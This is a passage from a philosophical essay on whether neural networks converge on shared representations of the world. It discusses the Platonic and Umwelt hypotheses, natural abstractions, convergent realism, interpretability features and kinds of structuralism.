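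Results for other kinds of model are also mixed. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins, and found that their representations became more alike as their performance improved. The paper presents this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) used recordings of six people watching a television series to compare models trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Models whose activations carried more information about the recordings were more alike, but larger models were not consistently more alike. The more informative models also matched language models better in the overall arrangement of their representations, though not consistently in their nearest neighbours.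 Gröger and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for pictures and captions.

Because the result depends so much on the measure, looking for a single degree of similarity may be a mistake. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by listing every criterion on which they count as aligned. A realist could accept this and believe only in the shared structure that the list supports, such as a division between animals and vehicles.

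### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has offered a theoretical reason to expect different models to arrive at the same concepts. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, the world makes certain summaries useful to almost any mind. In his example, the molecules of a gas in a container collide so often that the details of their motion soon become useless for prediction, and only a few quantities, such as the energy, the volume and the number of particles, still help. In 2025 he wrote that this is "a property of the physical gas", whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

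Wentworth also states conditions under which different minds should arrive at the same summary. The parts of a system must be approximately independent once you know the summary, and you must be able to work out the summary from any one part. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 2,000 times. Once you know its bias, you can learn nothing more about the last 1,000 tosses from the first 1,000, and either half is enough to estimate the bias. Two observers who saw different halves would therefore both have reason to form the concept of the coin's bias, and their estimates would be close.

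This explains why minds should agree where such summaries exist, but it leaves open how much of the world has them. Even for a gas, which is a favourable example, people make some of the choices. For instance, the entropy physicists calculate for a gas can depend on how finely they divide up its possible states. It is harder to say what the corresponding summary would be for a concept such as "honesty".

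### Convergent realism

Both hypotheses resemble convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories are getting closer to one true account of the world. Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd defended versions of this view, and the pessimistic induction is a historical objection to it. Later theories often reproduce the successful predictions of earlier ones without keeping their account of what exists. Einstein's theory of gravity agrees closely with Newton's about most planetary motions, but it replaces Newton's force between bodies with a curvature of space and time.

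Even the predictions usually agree only approximately. According to Galileo's law, falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, whereas according to Newton's theory, the rate increases slightly as they approach the earth. The difference is too small to notice for a stone dropped from a tower, which is why Galileo's law worked, but strictly speaking the two theories contradict each other. Two networks might likewise classify nearly every ordinary picture the same way while using concepts that give different results in unusual cases.

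Agreement among experts has also been a poor guide to truth when they shared their evidence and training. Most of the astronomers who used Ptolemy's circles, for instance, had learned the system from the same tradition. Researchers can't rerun the history of astronomy with different books, but they can change the data networks are trained on and see whether the networks still agree.

### The Umwelt hypothesis

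Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer a rival explanation of the agreement. "Umwelt" is Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that a particular organism can sense and act on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, but don't see red. A network has an Umwelt too, which depends on its design, training data and task. Bosch and colleagues argue that systems develop similar representations where these constraints overlap.

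Today's networks share many such constraints. Vision models mostly learn from photographs that people took of things they found interesting, and many learn to sort the photographs into categories that people already named. Language models learn from what people wrote about the same things. Some agreement between the two is therefore to be expected, and it may show only that both have learned to represent the world roughly as people do.

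Bosch and colleagues contrast their view with "universality", the claim that all sufficiently capable systems converge on a single best way of representing the world.

| | Universality | Umwelt hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Why do models agree? | they are approaching the best representation of one world | they have similar data, tasks and limits |
| Why do capable models differ? | noise or incomplete learning | they are adapted to different conditions |
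| What if researchers train models on very different data and tasks? | the models still converge as they improve | they form separate groups |

The differences researchers have found so far seem systematic. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in humans. Many vision networks recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely more on shape, and networks that perform better don't always resemble the brain more closely. This counts against the idea that every difference is an error. But the Platonic hypothesis is about what happens as models gain data and capacity, so a defender can say that shrimps and present-day networks are too limited to test it. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee would not acquire human representations even if it had a larger brain and more data, which is plausible but hard to check.

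They propose training networks on a much wider range of data, including smells and echolocation, and with a wider range of designs and goals. Researchers could then find out where agreement stops and which constraints it depends on. The scientific models of molecules and proteins already widen the range somewhat, since they don't learn from everyday photographs. But scientists still chose which substances to study and which properties to record.

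Bosch and colleagues link universality to realism and their own view to pragmatism, on which a good representation captures whatever matters for the system's goals. But someone can reject the idea of a single best representation and remain a realist about what the different representations describe. The ultraviolet patterns that bees see are really on the flowers, so a representation can suit one species and still be true. Bosch and colleagues also accept that sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal solid obstacles, and a realist will add that these senses agree because the obstacle is there.

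Agreement between models also leaves it unclear what they represent. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. If a network's "dog" direction responds to dogs and to foxes in poor light, it might represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "dog or fox in poor light". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measuring what varies together can't determine which interpretation is right, and that researchers would need to examine how a system uses its representations in a task. In the film review example, two networks could have very similar activations because both track words of praise, and both would then misjudge a sarcastic review.

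### Learning about the world from a network

This problem matters in practice when scientists examine a network to learn about the system it was trained on. Some philosophers object that scientists use "feature" to mean three different things: something in the network's parameters, a pattern that an interpretability method displays, and a property of the real system. The first two are not unique. Networks trained for the same task can differ internally, as sparse autoencoders do when only their random starting values change. Different interpretability methods can also highlight different patterns.

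For example, researchers have trained networks to estimate basic properties of the universe from maps of its matter. In one analysis, dense peaks in the maps appeared to be important, while in another, the empty regions between them did. Both may contain useful information. A scientist who already knows what to expect can choose the more sensible result, but someone hoping to discover something new can't choose that way. The critics conclude that scientists should use these features only as instruments, not as evidence about the world.

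That conclusion seems too strong if it rules out using features as clues. A scientist who notices the empty regions in a network's analysis can then test directly how much information those regions contain. The evidence for the discovery would then come from the maps, not the network.

Another question is whether a network represents its subject the way scientific models do. Emily Sullivan has argued that it does, much as highly simplified "toy" models do. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, disagrees, at least about general-purpose networks applied to scientific data. Scientists who use a toy model connect its parts to parts of the world and reason from one to the other. With a general-purpose network, they usually just read off a prediction. Probes and patching can explain how the network reached that prediction, but they don't necessarily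 give scientists a representation of the world to reason with.

Some philosophers define scientific representation more loosely, by the inferences a model supports rather than by any relation between its parts and the world. A network could meet such a definition if any inference from a model to its subject counts, but Kieval worries that "representation" would then mean very little. He suggests that scientists can do better by building background knowledge into the network's design. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is built to favor estimates of the distances between amino acids that obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points can't be greater than the distance by way of a third. Kieval thinks constraints like this give scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe the network has learned real structure.

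The general-purpose network that predicted orbits without recovering Newton's law fits this account. But a sensible constraint is better at ruling out bad representations than at identifying the one a network has learned. For example, every possible shape of a protein obeys the triangle inequality, so that constraint can't identify the correct shape.

### Kinds of structuralism

Networks seem to share relations between things, if they share anything, so these views are naturally compared with structuralism in the philosophy of science. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) distinguishes four positions. Structural realists hold that structures exist in nature and that scientists discover them, while structural idealists hold that people impose them for their own purposes. Eliminative structuralists believe that only structures exist. Non-eliminative structuralists also believe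 in objects, but define them by their place in a structure.

Culcu classifies a paper by whether it treats neurons or features as things in their own right, and whether it treats structure as discovered or imposed. If the paper treats structure as discovered, Culcu also asks whether it treats that structure as an empirical pattern or a mathematical object. Culcu classified three of five machine learning papers as structural idealist, one as eliminative, one as non-eliminative, and none as structural realist.

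These figures are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because one person did all the coding and chose the papers partly for being easy to follow. The sample also left out the Platonic representation hypothesis, an obvious candidate for structural realism. The labels can hide mixed positions. A researcher who thinks that a network's design imposed a structure on its data, and that this structure is really there in the network, is an idealist about the structure's relation to the world and a realist about the network.

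### Testing the cause of agreement

Agreement between models does not by itself favour realism or instrumentalism. Realists can explain it by saying that the models have found the structure of the world, and instrumentalists by saying that they have found similar solutions to similar problems. Both can also use the agreement, for example to apply findings about one model to another. It supports one explanation over the other only if researchers can test what caused it.

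One way to test this would be to use simulated worlds, where researchers know the underlying laws. They could give networks very different tasks under the same laws, then keep the tasks and change the laws. If networks with different tasks develop similar representations, and those representations change when the laws do, that would be good evidence that the world's structure is responsible. If the representations depend mainly on the task, the Umwelt hypothesis would be more plausible. The result could easily be mixed, with the laws shaping some representations and the tasks shaping others.

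Stein's instrumentalist would have as much reason as a realist to run this experiment, because the result would show how far a model's representations can be trusted outside the task that produced them.
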